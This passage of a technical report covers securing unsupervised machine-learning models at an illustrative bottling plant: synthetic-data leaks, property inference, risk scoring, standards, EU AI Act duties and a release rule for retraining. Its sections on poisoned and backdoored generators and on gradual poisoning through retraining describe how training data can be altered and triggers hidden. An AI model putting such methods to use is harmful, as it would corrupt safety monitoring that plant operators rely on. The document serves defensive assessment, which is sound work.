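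The synthetic data degraded simple statistics more than it degraded the classifiers. One type of hospital charge averaged between 9,000 and 11,000 in the real data, but between 218,000 and 232,000 in the synthetic data, even without differential privacy. This was mainly because the researchers had set the column's range without looking at the private data. Using the real range greatly reduced the error but exposed outliers again. Taking the range from a sensor's data sheet could cause a milder version of this problem. The vibration sensor measures from 0 to 10 millimetres per second, while most pumps stay below 5.

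For time series, Zhumagambetov and colleagues argue that existing differential privacy methods would make their generators less useful without improving privacy. Their argument rests on the finding that attacks already failed above 500 sequences, so it may not hold for a small archive or a stronger attack.

Public data may help synthetic data stay useful while protecting privacy. *Privacy-Aware Time Series Synthesis via Public Knowledge Distillation* (2025) presents a diffusion model that uses related public data to help generate synthetic versions of private time series, and tests it on financial, energy and commodity data. A bottling plant could try using weather records and public holidays, which affect how much people drink and reveal nothing about the plant.

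### Secrets that appear in every record

The bottling plant's most valuable secret might be its recipe. If the plant mixes 5.4 parts water with one part syrup, and every record shows this ratio with small variations, removing any one record would not hide the recipe.

Differential privacy would even allow the plant to publish the average ratio. Suppose the plant has 10,000 records and limits the ratio in each to between 4 and 7. Changing one record can then move the average by at most 3/10,000, or 0.0003. A standard method adds random noise whose average size is 0.0003/ε. With an ε of 1, the published average would typically be off by 0.0003, so a competitor would learn the recipe even though every record was protected.

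Adding noise to each record doesn't do much to hide the average either. Wang, Lin and Fanti (2026) explain in *QuanText* that such noise usually averages zero, so most of it cancels out across a dataset. If the plant added noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each of 10,000 ratios, the average would still be accurate to about 0.005.

Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings (2020) discuss this problem in *Attribute Privacy*. Their examples include a chemical experiment in which the secret is whether the probability of adding a compound in each trial is 0.2 or 0.8. They point out that group protection is useful only for groups that are small compared with the dataset. Protecting all 10,000 of the plant's records as a group would require 10,000 times as much noise in the average, about 3, and the supplier would learn nothing from the result.

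Attackers can learn such properties from synthetic records without access to the generator. *Property Inference Attacks Against GANs* (2021) introduced attacks of this kind on GANs, and *PriSampler* (2023) extended them to diffusion models by estimating proportions in the training data from generated samples. The supplier could average the ratio in the synthetic records, and this estimate will be more accurate if the generator reproduces the real data more faithfully.

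*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) argues that such attacks are not a significant privacy risk, because they reveal information about a dataset but not about any particular person. That is reasonable for patients or customers, but it does not apply to a plant that wants to protect its recipe, because the dataset as a whole describes the plant.

Even with the ratio column deleted, the supplier could calculate the ratio by dividing the water flow by the syrup flow, or estimate it from the drink's density. Wang and colleagues make a similar criticism of the sampling defence in *PriSampler*, which changes the secret proportion but leaves related properties that an attacker can use to work out the original proportion.

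Their own method changes the secret and the related properties together. It prepares several possible distributions, picks one at random from those closest to the real data, and rewrites the records to match. For the recipe, the plant could prepare ratios of 4.5, 5.0, 5.5, 6.0 and 6.5 and choose randomly between the two nearest to 5.4. It would then have to change the flows and densities to match. If it published a ratio of 5.5, the supplier would know only that the true value was between 5.0 and 6.0.

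Wang and colleagues designed the method for text, and their privacy proof depends on ideal conditions, so this example only illustrates the principle. In *Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms*, Chen (2022) tested other ways to hide dataset properties and found that they kept the data substantially more useful than group protection did. Still, any method that hides the ratio has to distort it in the records. If the supplier needs the exact ratio to set up the filling machines, no generator can both provide and hide it, so the plant has to rely on a confidentiality agreement.

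### Poisoned generators

Unlike a leak, tampering harms the receiver of the records. If an intruder alters the generator's training data so that a low outlet flow from a half-full tank looks normal, the generator will produce records with that combination. Any model trained on those records may then fail to flag a jammed valve, even at a company the intruder has never had access to.

A generator can also multiply a few false records. Suppose an intruder alters two of the plant's 10,000 real records. If the generator keeps the same proportion and the supplier receives 100,000 synthetic records, about 20 will resemble the false ones. The nearest-neighbour detector in the contamination tests by Ozbek and colleagues could accept an attack once the training data contained five similar records. Such a detector would still raise an alarm if it were trained on the real data, but might not if it were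 trained on the synthetic data. However, generators often miss rare patterns, so two altered records might not be enough.

A backdoored generator produces false records only under a condition the attacker has chosen, and normal records otherwise. For instance, it might produce false records for only one product, or only for certain random inputs. If one input in 100,000 triggered the false output, a tester who generated 10,000 records would have only about a 10% chance of seeing a false record, and would then have to recognize it as false.

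Mohus and Li found that researchers had used poisoning against most types of unsupervised model. The two classifier defences that they consider unsuitable for generators are fine-pruning and activation clustering, and the way these work suggests why:

- Fine-pruning depends on checking that a classifier still gives the right answers after losing the neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs. A generator's input is random numbers, which have no right answer. Neurons that look inactive may also be the ones that produce rare but real events, such as a hot week.
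- Activation clustering takes all the training inputs that a classifier puts in one class and checks whether they cause two different patterns of activity inside the network. In a GAN, the training records never pass through the generator, which also has no classes to sort them into.

Testers therefore have to look mainly at the output. They can check whether synthetic records satisfy known physical relations, such as the one between a tank's flows and its level, and compare the records with real ones from a period that plant staff trust. Comparing them with the generator's training data would miss the poisoning, because both contain the false records.

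Differential privacy gives some protection against tampering because it limits the effect of each record, whether real or false. With an ε of 1 and a δ of 0, one altered record can make any outcome at most 2.7 times as likely, and two can make it at most 7.4 times as likely. Differential privacy does almost nothing against someone who controls a sensor and can alter its reading in every record.

There is much less evidence about tampering with generators than about leaks from them. The mechanism is plausible, and Zhou and colleagues showed that a backdoored clustering network can behave almost normally on clean data. But no one has yet measured how tampering with a generator affects industrial models trained with synthetic sensor records.

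### Losing rare events without an attacker

Synthetic data can also be wrong because it omits rare events. Zhumagambetov and colleagues mention mode collapse, in which a generator reproduces only part of the variety in its training data. Differential privacy makes this worse, because hiding whether a single unusual day was in the data also makes that day hard to reproduce.

Repeated training can remove rare events even when each generator works perfectly. Suppose three of the plant's 1,000 records show a jammed valve. A generator that has learned this share exactly draws 1,000 new records, and the chance that none shows a jam is

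$$(1-0.003)^{1000}\approx 0.05$$

If the supplier trains a second generator on these records, a third on the output of the second, and so on, the number of jams changes at random with each generator. Once it reaches zero, it stays there, because the later generators have no jams in their training data. The chance that the jams have disappeared is about 5% after the first generator, 39% after the fifth and 60% after the tenth. Real generators also make errors, which could make the jams disappear sooner.

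Repeatedly training models on synthetic data tends to remove rare events, and the result can look like sabotage. The supplier's model may raise a false alarm the next time a valve jams or, if it is a clustering model, put the jam in the wrong group. Poisoning, by contrast, adds or changes patterns to suit someone's purpose. Counting known events helps to tell the two apart. If jams, hot weeks and cleaning cycles have all become rarer, repeated training is the more likely cause, but a change in only one of them is a reason to check the training data more closely.

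The plant can prevent the permanent loss by including its original records whenever it trains a new generator. The supplier never had those records, so it should ask the plant for a new synthetic set instead of generating more from the old one.

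## Assessing the risk before a model is used

Engineers can change a model most easily before anyone relies on it, while they can still choose another method, add a sensor or decide that they don't need a model. An assessment at that point has six steps: listing the models, tracing each output to its worst plausible consequence, tracing each input to the people who can alter it, writing threat scenarios, testing those scenarios offline, and recording a decision with a review date.

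### Models, outputs and inputs

The list should include models that the plant did not build. Some industrial devices now come with AI built in, and CISA advises operators to use contracts that require vendors to disclose AI features and where the models run. It also recommends asking for a software bill of materials, which lists a product's components. This document might reveal a clustering library, but it would not normally show whose pumps the maker used for training or whether the unit keeps learning from the plant's own readings. More simply, purchasing staff can ask the vendor whether the product learns any of its limits or categories from past data. If it does, it belongs on the plant's list, even if the vendor does not call it AI.

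The plant records each model's owner, the source of its training data, the date it was last retrained and everyone who uses its output. At the bottling plant, those users include the supplier that sets warning limits from the synthetic records.

To trace the outputs, the engineers assume that the output is wrong, whether or not an attacker caused the error, and work out what people and machines would do next. They should count a safeguard only if it would still work when the model's data are false. A float switch on a separate circuit would count, but an automatic cut-off that uses the same level sensor as the autoencoder would not. If the worst plausible consequence is trivial, as when a clustering is used only to colour a chart in the annual report, the assessment of that model can stop here, without threat scenarios.

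The engineers then trace each input back to its source and write down who could change it between the sensor and the retraining pipeline. Training data, alarm thresholds and software updates are inputs too. It helps to mark every value that can't be checked against anything else in the plant, such as each pump's vibration reading.

### Scenarios, tests and decisions

A useful threat scenario is a sentence or two covering who acts, what they change, what happens and what they gain. "An attacker poisons the model" is too vague to test. "The inspection contractor reports high readings for pumps in good condition and earns more visits" is specific enough, because the plant can compare some of the contractor's readings with those from a second instrument. Accidents that would have the same effect, such as a loose sensor, belong next to the scenario because one safeguard may cover both.

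Before testing a scenario, the engineers decide what would count as failure, such as a jammed valve raising no alarm for 10 minutes. Otherwise they may be tempted to accept whatever result they get. CISA recommends starting with quick, rough tests on equipment set aside for testing, moving on to more realistic setups with real hardware, and only then testing in production. It also warns against exposing production data in test environments. This matters most for the synthetic data generator, because a test copy of its training data contains the plant's secrets.

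The table applies the steps to the bottling plant. The decisions are examples, and a plant with other safeguards could reasonably decide differently.

| Step | Pump clusters | Tank autoencoder | Synthetic data generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner and use | Maintenance planner, sets inspections | Process engineer, alerts operators | Data engineer, supplies records to the machine supplier |
| Worst plausible consequence | A worn pump loses three of four yearly inspections, seizes and stops the line | The tank overflows and no alarm appears | The supplier learns of a secret order, or sets wrong warning limits |
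| Who can alter or misuse the data | Contractor, anyone who can edit the historian | Anyone who controls the sensors' controller or chooses the training data | The supplier can read the records, and historian users can alter the training data |
| Scenario | The contractor skips a pump and enters an old, low reading to save time | An intruder reports a level just below the set point, so the tank keeps filling | The supplier tests whether a day with 160,000 bottles was in the training data |
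| Offline test | Change one reading in a copy and see which schedules change | Replay recorded data with one sensor altered, then two | Train with and without one unusual day, and see whether a colleague can tell the outputs apart |
| Decision | Use a fixed vibration limit, and take a second reading before reducing inspections | Use the model for maintenance, and fit a separate float switch against overflow | Leave out the secret order, send only the records needed and sign a confidentiality agreement |
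| Review | After 12 months, or when the contractor changes | After 6 months, or after a new tank or recipe | Before each delivery |

The decision on the pumps follows CISA's advice to consider whether an established technology would meet the need before turning to a more complex AI system. With one vibration value per pump, k-means with centres at 1.2 and 4.2 does little more than split the pumps at 2.7 millimetres per second, a limit the planner could set by hand. With a fixed limit, a false reading would still put its own pump on the wrong schedule but could no longer change any other pump's schedule. The planner would have to reset the limit if the plant bought pumps that normally vibrate more.

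The record of the decision should state who made it, what evidence they used, and which changes would reopen it before the review date. *AI cybersecurity standard (ETSI EN 304 223)*, a summary by the consultancy Management Solutions, reports that under the standard, organizations should treat major updates as significant changes and reassess security. A full reassessment after every monthly retraining would be too much work for most plants, so new data sources, a new use for the output, or a different training method are better triggers.

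### Why risk scores should not be multiplied

Many firms rank risks by scoring likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplying the two. Suppose the bottling plant scores a yearly chance between 0.1% and 1% as 2 for likelihood, and anything above 50% as 5. For impact, it scores a loss between 10,000 and 100,000 as 3, and one above 1,000,000 as 5. The expected loss in the last column is the chance multiplied by the loss.

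| Scenario | Chance per year | Loss | Scores | Product | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms stop filling for a morning | 60% | 12,000 | 5 and 3 | 15 | 7,200 |
| Hidden wear wrecks a pump and closes the plant for weeks | 0.8% | 2,000,000 | 2 and 5 | 10 | 16,000 |

Multiplying the scores ranks the false alarms first, although the hidden wear has more than twice the expected loss. The scores are ordinal, meaning they only give an order. A loss that scores 4 is larger than one that scores 2, but not necessarily twice as large. The plant could instead label the five impact bands 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which keeps the same order. The products would then be 20 for the false alarms and 32 for the hidden wear, reversing the ranking even though the risks had not changed.

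If every step on both scales meant a tenfold increase, the scores would work like logarithms, and the plant should add them rather than multiply them. Even then, two scenarios with the same total could differ nearly a hundredfold in risk, because each band on each scale covers a tenfold range.

Ordinal scores justify ranking one scenario above another only when it scores higher on one scale and no lower on the other. For everything else, the plant does better with rough ranges in real units, such as "between 0.2% and 2% a year". These figures are often guesses too, but colleagues can challenge a guess in real units, and the plant can compare it with later events.

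### When a control pays for itself

Suppose a control costs 20,000 a year and halves the chance of a 1,000,000 loss. If *C* is the yearly cost, *r* the share of the risk that the control removes and *L* the loss, the control breaks even at a yearly chance of

$$p^{*}=\frac{C}{rL}=\frac{20{,}000}{0.5\times 1{,}000{,}000}=4\%$$

If the chance of an incident is above 4% a year, the control saves more than it costs on average. This threshold depends heavily on *r*, the share of the risk that the control removes. A control that removes only a quarter of the risk breaks even at 8%, while one that removes 80% breaks even at 2.5%. Engineers can improve the estimate of *r* by running the same scenario offline with and without the control.

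The calculation helps even though nobody at the plant is likely to know the yearly chance of an attack, because the team only has to judge whether that chance is above or below 4%, or one loss in 25 years. The calculation can also include every cause that the control would address. If faulty sensors alone create a 3% chance of the same loss, and the control would halve that too, attacks need to add only one percentage point to bring the total to 4%.

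A history without losses is weaker evidence of safety than managers may think. If the chance of a loss is 4% a year, a plant has a 66% chance of going ten years without one, and the chance of a loss-free run falls below 5% only after 74 years. Pooling the records of similar plants provides the same amount of evidence in fewer years, provided that those plants would have recognized an attack and not mistaken it for an ordinary equipment failure.

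When the team can estimate the chance only as a range, such as 1% to 10%, it can compare the two possible mistakes. If the plant buys the control and the true chance is 1%, it spends 20,000 a year to avoid an expected loss of 5,000, wasting 15,000. If it doesn't buy the control and the true chance is 10%, it gives up a net saving of 30,000 a year. Buying therefore risks the smaller loss. The two losses would be equal if the upper limit were 7%, so the decision depends on the upper limit, which the team should be able to support with a concrete scenario.

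Cheap controls should come first. A second vibration reading that costs 1,000 a year and removes a fifth of the same risk breaks even when the chance of an incident is 0.5%. If the chance was 4.5%, the second reading lowers it to 3.6%, and the control costing 20,000 no longer pays for itself.

Averages like these are suitable for losses the firm can absorb, but they are a poor basis for decisions about injuries or a loss that would close the company. In those cases, safety law and the risk of ruin the owners will accept should set the limit.

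### CISA's sample assessment, redone

The first three principles of the joint guidance that CISA and its partners published on 3 December 2025 cover much of this procedure. Principle 1 is for operators to understand AI. It lists ten kinds of risk, beginning with the manipulation of data, models and software, and recommends training staff to check a model's output against other evidence, including their own senses. Principle 2 covers the business case, data and vendors. Here CISA notes that a model may retain short-lived measurements, such as flow rates, in statistical form long after the plant would have discarded them, which is how the synthetic records could reveal a secret order. Principle 3 covers governance and testing, and calls for senior management, plant specialists and the security team to share responsibility.

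These principles are a good checklist, but they do not distinguish models that learn without labels from other models or explain how to trace a false reading to a physical consequence. For example, the sample assessment of predictive maintenance for an industrial generator lists only one risk, premature replacement. A model that never predicted a failure would never cause a premature replacement, so by this assessment it would carry no risk.

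In the sample, CISA requires "reliable predictive failure detection" but gives no figure. The table keeps the sample's main elements and adds the two missing risks.

| Element | CISA's sample | Added for missed failures | Added for manipulated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence | The plant replaces equipment too early | The generator fails without warning | Someone causes or hides a warning when it suits them |
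| People involved | Operations, maintenance, equipment owners | Safety engineer | Security team, whoever calibrates the sensors |
| Requirement | Few false alarms, protected data, a log of access and changes | The model flags an agreed share of past failures 30 days ahead | A separate instrument confirms the reading before anyone cancels an inspection |
| Test before use | Not specified | Replay of data from before recorded failures | Replay with one sensor altered |
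| Measure of success | 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs, 10% better equipment effectiveness | Failures without warning, counted separately | Mismatches between the model and technicians' findings |

A manipulated model could appear successful for a while under the original measures. If a false reading keeps a worn generator out of the workshop, maintenance costs fall and the project moves closer to its 15% target. Downtime would eventually reveal the problem, but slowly. A site that averages four independent failures a year has a 43% chance of three or fewer in any one year even if nothing has improved, so one good year is weak evidence of a 25% reduction.

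Protecting stored and transmitted data would stop some tampering, and a log could reveal edits to the data historian. Neither would help if someone loosened a vibration sensor, because the reading would already be false when the system recorded it. The separate instrument is meant to detect this kind of tampering.

The added risks also change the alarm threshold. Suppose an early replacement wastes 50,000 and an unexpected failure costs 500,000. Early replacement is then cheaper on average whenever the chance of failure exceeds 10%. A team that considered only the cost of premature replacement would probably wait for much stronger evidence.

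CISA presents the sample as fictional, and its wider guidance covers both manipulation and missed information. But using the sample as a template is dangerous, and a busy maintenance department might well do so.

### What the standards contribute

IEC 62443, the main international series of standards for the security of industrial control systems, helps most with tracing inputs. Under its part on risk assessment, engineers divide a plant into zones, which group equipment with similar security needs, and conduits, which connect them. They then set a target security level for each, from 1 for casual or accidental misuse to 4 for skilled attackers with large resources. At the bottling plant, this would identify every connection through which an outsider could reach the historian. It helps less with the pump contractor, who enters a false reading through an account the plant issued. The method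 also treats a model much like other software, so it has no step for assessing how training data shape the model's later behavior.

MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of known techniques against AI systems, helps with writing scenarios. It is maintained by MITRE, a US non-profit research organization, and includes poisoning and evasion. CISA recommends using it alongside ATT&CK for Enterprise, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on business networks. MITRE's separate ATT&CK matrix for industrial control systems fits a plant even better because it includes forged process readings. The planner cannot use any of these catalogues to estimate how much damage a technique would do to a particular pump schedule.

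The NIST AI Risk Management Framework, which CISA also recommends, is voluntary and has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Its main contribution is organizational. "Govern" means giving someone responsibility for the risk, which addresses one of the barriers practitioners report. But NIST leaves each organization to choose its measures and decide how much risk to tolerate. For the pump clusters, choosing a measure is the hard part because the plant has no correct grouping to compare them with.

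*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI, is the closest thing to a baseline for AI security. It sets out 13 principles, from design to disposal, which include evaluating threats, tracking assets, securing the supply chain and documenting data and models. ETSI adopted it as a European Standard on 8 December 2025 and gave national bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish it and withdraw conflicting standards. Separate ETSI documents give implementation examples and explain how to check conformity.

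ETSI's glossary is inconsistent about unsupervised models. One entry defines training as exposing a model to "labelled data", which would exclude all three of the bottling plant's models. The exclusion looks accidental, because another entry defines "model training" without mentioning labels, and the definition of an AI system is broad enough to include unsupervised models. The glossary defines data poisoning but not membership inference, the main concern about the synthetic records. A plant that uses the standard should add unsupervised training and membership inference to its own assessment.

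Another standard, ISO/IEC 27090, covers threats specific to AI systems. Serbia's standards institute lists it as published, with a date of 14 October 2026. According to its scope statement, it provides organizations of every size with information on the consequences of these threats and on ways to detect and mitigate them (ISO/IEC, 2026). It is therefore more a source of guidance for an assessment than a set of requirements to certify against. CISA observed in December 2025 that international technical standards for AI were broadly designed for office IT, so plants still need to combine them with IEC 62443 or something similar.

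### The robustness duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act makes this kind of work a legal duty for some systems. *Article 15*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires "high-risk" AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their lifecycle. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against data poisoning, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. If a system keeps learning in use, its developers must also reduce the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs. A detector that retrains on readings it has accepted has a very similar feedback loop.

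These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI covered by EU product safety law. The stated reasons include delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, lists the Omnibus as Regulation 2026/1744, published on 24 July 2026, and the National Law Review reports that it entered into force on 27 July.

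The amending act removes machinery from most of the AI Act and directs the Commission to add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. The maker of the bottling plant's filling machines would have to meet those requirements if it used a high-risk model to keep workers safe.

Many maintenance models will fall outside the high-risk category, because high-risk status depends largely on whether a model is a "safety component". The amended definition covers components meant to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, and components whose failure endangers them. The European Parliament and Council say that systems meant solely for optimizing performance, or for quality control unrelated to safety, have no safety function.

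It is hard to tell which anomaly detectors count as high-risk. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, which gives examples linked to draft guidelines, classes a grid anomaly detector as high-risk if it supports decisions on critical functions such as shutdown. It excludes a detector that gives operators an early warning as one precaution among several, and predictive maintenance for gas pipelines where independent safety systems keep running. However, McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, lists detecting maintenance needs as a safety function if neglecting them may directly compromise physical integrity. The draft also excludes systems used only for cybersecurity. A water utility's autoencoder could therefore be high-risk when used to prevent overflows but not when used only to detect network intrusions, even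 with identical weights.

According to McCann FitzGerald, the critical infrastructure category covers only operators that a government has designated as critical, and the Commission's consultation on the draft ran until 23 June 2026. Systems in use before 2 December 2027 stay outside the Act unless their design changes significantly, though public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Routine retraining on the same kind of data may not count as a design change, but an operator should get legal advice before relying on that.

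The bottling plant's three models are probably not high-risk. The category concerns physical safety, so a leaked recipe or a contractor's inflated readings would not bring a model into it, however much money the plant lost. The plant may still have duties under NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, which covers industrial food production and may include a larger drinks manufacturer. Bayern Innovativ's *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure* notes that NIS2 remains in force despite the postponement.

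Providers of high-risk clustering models will also have difficulty measuring performance. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) argues that the Act's robustness and cybersecurity requirements both demand resilience against disruptions to performance, which providers cannot show without a measure of performance. Article 15 also obliges them to declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use. Because they have no correct groups from which to calculate accuracy, they might have to report an indirect measure, such as how often technicians' findings agree with the model's groups.

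### Whether assessments change what firms do

None of the four practitioner studies of machine learning security followed firms before and after an assessment, so they cannot show whether assessments lead to better protection. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, the number of safeguards was linked to how likely participants thought an attack was, so an assessment that changed this judgement might lead to action. But persuading managers that a risk exists may not be enough, because most of the organizations that Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed were not ready to assign staff to AI security, although they already called it important.

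Legal duties could encourage assessments but also distort them. Under the amended AI Act, whether a system counts as having a safety function depends on the purpose its provider gives it. A vendor therefore has some incentive to describe a borderline model as an optimization tool, and its customers may conclude from that label that they do not need to do their own assessment.

A plant can check with little effort whether its assessments lead to changes. Before the assessment starts, each model's owner writes down how they intend to use the model and with which safeguards. Afterwards, someone compares these notes with the assessment's decisions, and at the review date checks which changes the plant actually made. At the bottling plant, a fixed vibration limit and a float switch would both count as changes. If the float switch is still on order a year later, the risk of an overflow is unchanged,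 even though the decision is on record.

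## Protecting a model in operation

A plant's assessment describes a model on the day it goes into service. Afterwards, the supplier sends updates, engineers retrain the model on new readings, and the people who can edit the historian change. The table lists the main protective measures in the order they apply during a model's life. The costs are rough estimates for the bottling plant, which already has a historian and makes backups.

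| Stage | Measure | Reason | Main cost | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Contract terms on AI features, data use and switching off | The plant cannot protect a model it does not know about or control | A few days of negotiation, perhaps a higher price | Purchasing manager, with the process engineer |
| Data | Signed snapshots, few people with write access | Later tampering becomes visible | One or two weeks to set up, then an hour a month | Data engineer |
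| Release | Comparison with a frozen reference, approval by a second person | Many small updates can add up to a large change | Half a day per update | Process engineer prepares, maintenance manager approves |
| Monitoring | Logs and a monthly test alarm | A silent detector may be broken | An hour a month | Process engineer |
| Incident response | Written plan for stopping, falling back and restoring | Night staff need to know what they may switch off | A day to write, half a day a year to practise | Plant manager, with the shift supervisors |
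| Retirement | Close accounts and data feeds, erase copies | An old model can still reveal plant data | One day | Data engineer |

### Terms to agree with the supplier

Besides disclosure of embedded AI, CISA's 2025 joint guidance recommends that contracts require the supplier to notify customers of any signs it finds that the AI can give improper advice. A data-use policy should state where the plant's data go, how the supplier encrypts and stores them, and whether it may train models on them. The plant should also ask whether the product can run on site without a constant connection to the supplier's cloud, and should control when AI features are on.

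A model that keeps learning needs separate switches for learning and detection. Suppose a vibration monitoring package adjusts its limits to recent readings, and the plant begins to doubt the contractor who takes them. With separate switches, staff can freeze the limits while they investigate, without losing every vibration alarm. A software update that replaces the model has the same effect as retraining, so the contract should require notice of such updates and a way to restore the earlier version.

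*AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and five other agencies, advises buyers to consider asking for a formal certificate that a model or dataset is free from known compromised data. Such a certificate covers only compromises the supplier knows about, but it gives the supplier a reason to check.

CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) says that older control products rarely come with a software bill of materials and suggests looking at how the supplier handles vulnerabilities instead. "Zero trust" means that no user or device is trusted merely for being inside the network. The guide covers industrial equipment in general, so applying it to models takes some inference. It describes opening a supplier's remote connection only during agreed maintenance windows, which would also stop the supplier from changing a model unannounced.

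A small buyer may not get all of these terms. The switch for learning and the notice of model changes matter most, and they should cost the supplier little. If the supplier refuses both, an instrument with a fixed limit may be the better purchase.

### Keeping track of the training data

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single reading in the file changes the code. A digital signature ties the code to the person who signed it. NSA recommends signing the original data, having anyone who revises the data sign the revision, and recording the changes in a ledger that allows only additions. If the database fails its certificate check at the start of a training run, NSA advises stopping the run and auditing the whole database.

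Every 30 days, the data engineer at the bottling plant could export the tank's 43,200 readings, add notes on calibrations and recipe changes, and sign the file. Calculating the file's hash takes seconds, so most of the work is writing the notes and keeping the signing key safe.

A signature shows that nobody has changed the file since it was signed, but false readings can be signed too, so the pump contractor's invented values would pass. Provenance records, which show where each reading came from, are more useful in this case. If one of the contractor's readings turns out to be false, the plant can find all of them and retrain the model without them.

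The 2026 guide describes setting read and write permissions for individual data points. The tank model's account would need only read access to level and flow. Ideally, the person who trains the model cannot edit the historian. In a small plant, one person may do both, in which case someone else should hold the signing key.

CISA considers signing more important than encryption in most cases for traffic inside the control network, partly because an expired certificate will not stop the process if the messages remain readable. It does call for encrypting data that enters or leaves that network, which would include the production figures the plant sends to a supplier.

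NSA also advises organizations not to store suspicious data. A plant should apply this advice carefully, because an odd vibration reading may be the only recorded sign that a pump is about to fail. The plant can protect the model and still keep this evidence by storing such readings outside the training set, where a technician can look at them.

### A release rule for retraining

CISA's joint guidance tells operators to keep refining their models with new plant data and to monitor them for signs of manipulation. It sets no limit on how far retraining may change a model. If an operator automated the retraining and added no other safeguards, the model would be open to the gradual poisoning described earlier.

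To tell drift from an attack, the NSA treats slow changes as more likely to be drift and abrupt ones as more likely to be an attack. This may well be right, since filters clog far more often than intruders poison models. But it would fail as a test for accepting data, because an attacker who knows the rule can make changes slowly, like the shift leader who warmed up the pump motor.

But a plant can retrain often without putting every new version into service. CISA advises validating models in simulated environments before deployment, and NSA calls for verification and validation each time new data enter a model. The following rule turns that advice into limits that a plant can check:

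1. **Quarantine.** New readings wait before anyone trains on them. The wait should be long enough for other evidence to arrive, such as the monthly filter inspection, so 30 days suits the tank.
2. **Comparison.** The engineer trains a candidate model and compares it with the version in service and with a frozen reference, using trusted data that never enter the training set.
3. **Two limits.** The candidate may differ only slightly from the version in service, and only by a fixed total from the reference.
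4. **Approval.** Someone who did not prepare the data, and who gains nothing from a quieter alarm, signs the release.
5. **Restoration.** The plant keeps the old model with its training data, scoring rule and threshold, and tests that it can reload them.

The trusted data for the tank would include normal readings from a month when technicians checked both sensors against other instruments. It would also include faults, which the engineer could record by partly closing the outlet valve during a rinse with water. Let *T* be this trusted set, and let *M(x)* with subscript *i* be the level or flow value in model *M*'s rebuilt version of reading *x*. The difference between two models is then

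$$\Delta(M,M')=\max_{x\in T}\ \max_{i}\ \lvert M(x)_i-M'(x)_i\rvert$$

Suppose the plant lets a new version's rebuilt values for the trusted readings differ by at most 0.02 from those of the version in service and 0.05 from those of the reference. Because the tank's score is its largest reconstruction error, no trusted reading's score can then fall more than 0.05 below its score under the reference. The weakest fault in the trusted set is an outlet flow of 0.20 that the reference rebuilds as 0.36, giving a score of 0.16. Its score under any released version is therefore at least 0.11, above the alarm threshold of 0.10. With only the 0.02 limit per update, twelve monthly updates could move a rebuilt value by 0.24.

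The guarantee holds only for faults in the trusted set, so the engineer should include several kinds of fault in it. The guarantee also fails if someone raises the threshold to 0.12, so the release should include the threshold. Ozbek and colleagues note that a detector can miss fewer attacks by flagging more of everything, so the engineer should check false alarms as well as missed faults.

### One rejected update

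The bottling plant trains its reference in December. From January, the reported outlet flow falls by 0.015 a month, and each new model learns the lower flow. The table shows the results for the stored reading of a jammed valve, (0.60, 0.15). For simplicity, the rebuilt flow falls by the same amount for every trusted reading and the rebuilt level does not change.

| Training data up to | Rebuilt flow | Change from previous version | Change from reference | Score | Decision |
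|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December (reference) | 0.360 | | | 0.210 | In service |
| January | 0.345 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.195 | Release |
| February | 0.330 | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.180 | Release |
| March | 0.315 | 0.015 | 0.045 | 0.165 | Release |
| April | 0.300 | 0.015 | 0.060 | 0.150 | Reject |

The April readings leave quarantine at the end of May, and the engineer tests the candidate in early June. The candidate fits recent data better than the March version does, so a test on recent data alone would have favoured it. It also stays within the limit per update. But it exceeds the cumulative limit, and the weakest trusted fault would now score exactly 0.10, too low for an alarm.

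The March version stays in service, and a technician takes a portable flow meter to the tank. By then the plant's own meter reports 0.31, compared with 0.40 in December. The next step depends on the portable meter:

- If it also shows 0.31, the flow has really fallen. The technician finds a clogged filter and cleans it, and the plant goes back to the December model, because the later ones have learned the clogging.
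- If it shows 0.40, the reported flow is false. The plant keeps the quarantined data as evidence and treats the case as an incident until it finds a fault in the meter.
- If the flow has fallen because of a deliberate change, such as a new outlet valve, the plant needs a new reference.

The rejection leaves time for this work, because if the decline continued at the same rate, the March version would not start raising false alarms on ordinary readings until September.

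Setting a new reference is the most dangerous step in the procedure, because the count toward the cumulative limit restarts from zero. The limit would hardly constrain an attacker who could trigger this step every few months. The step warrants the process that CISA describes for changes to industrial equipment, with reviews by engineering, safety, operations and maintenance, formal authorization, and a full backup before and after. Monthly updates within the limits need less work, and the plant could approve the procedure for them once.

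The limits in this example are illustrative. The plant should first measure how much the rebuilt values vary when an engineer trains the network several times on the same data. If they vary by 0.03, a limit of 0.02 would reject nearly everything. Ozbek and colleagues trained each detector with three random seeds, and most detectors' F1 scores varied by less than 0.01. This is encouraging, but rebuilt values can vary even when the scores are stable.

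A longer training window also slows an attacker, but it is no substitute for the frozen reference. In Kloft and Laskov's web tests, an attacker with full control over new data needed to overwrite at most 35% of the original training points, and sometimes none.

Computing time is unlikely to be an obstacle, and it is shorter than the engineer's half day of work. On nearly 280,000 normal records, Ozbek and colleagues trained PCA in 1.5 seconds and an ordinary autoencoder in about two minutes, though the autoencoder ran on a powerful graphics processor.

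### Principle 4 and the route of the data

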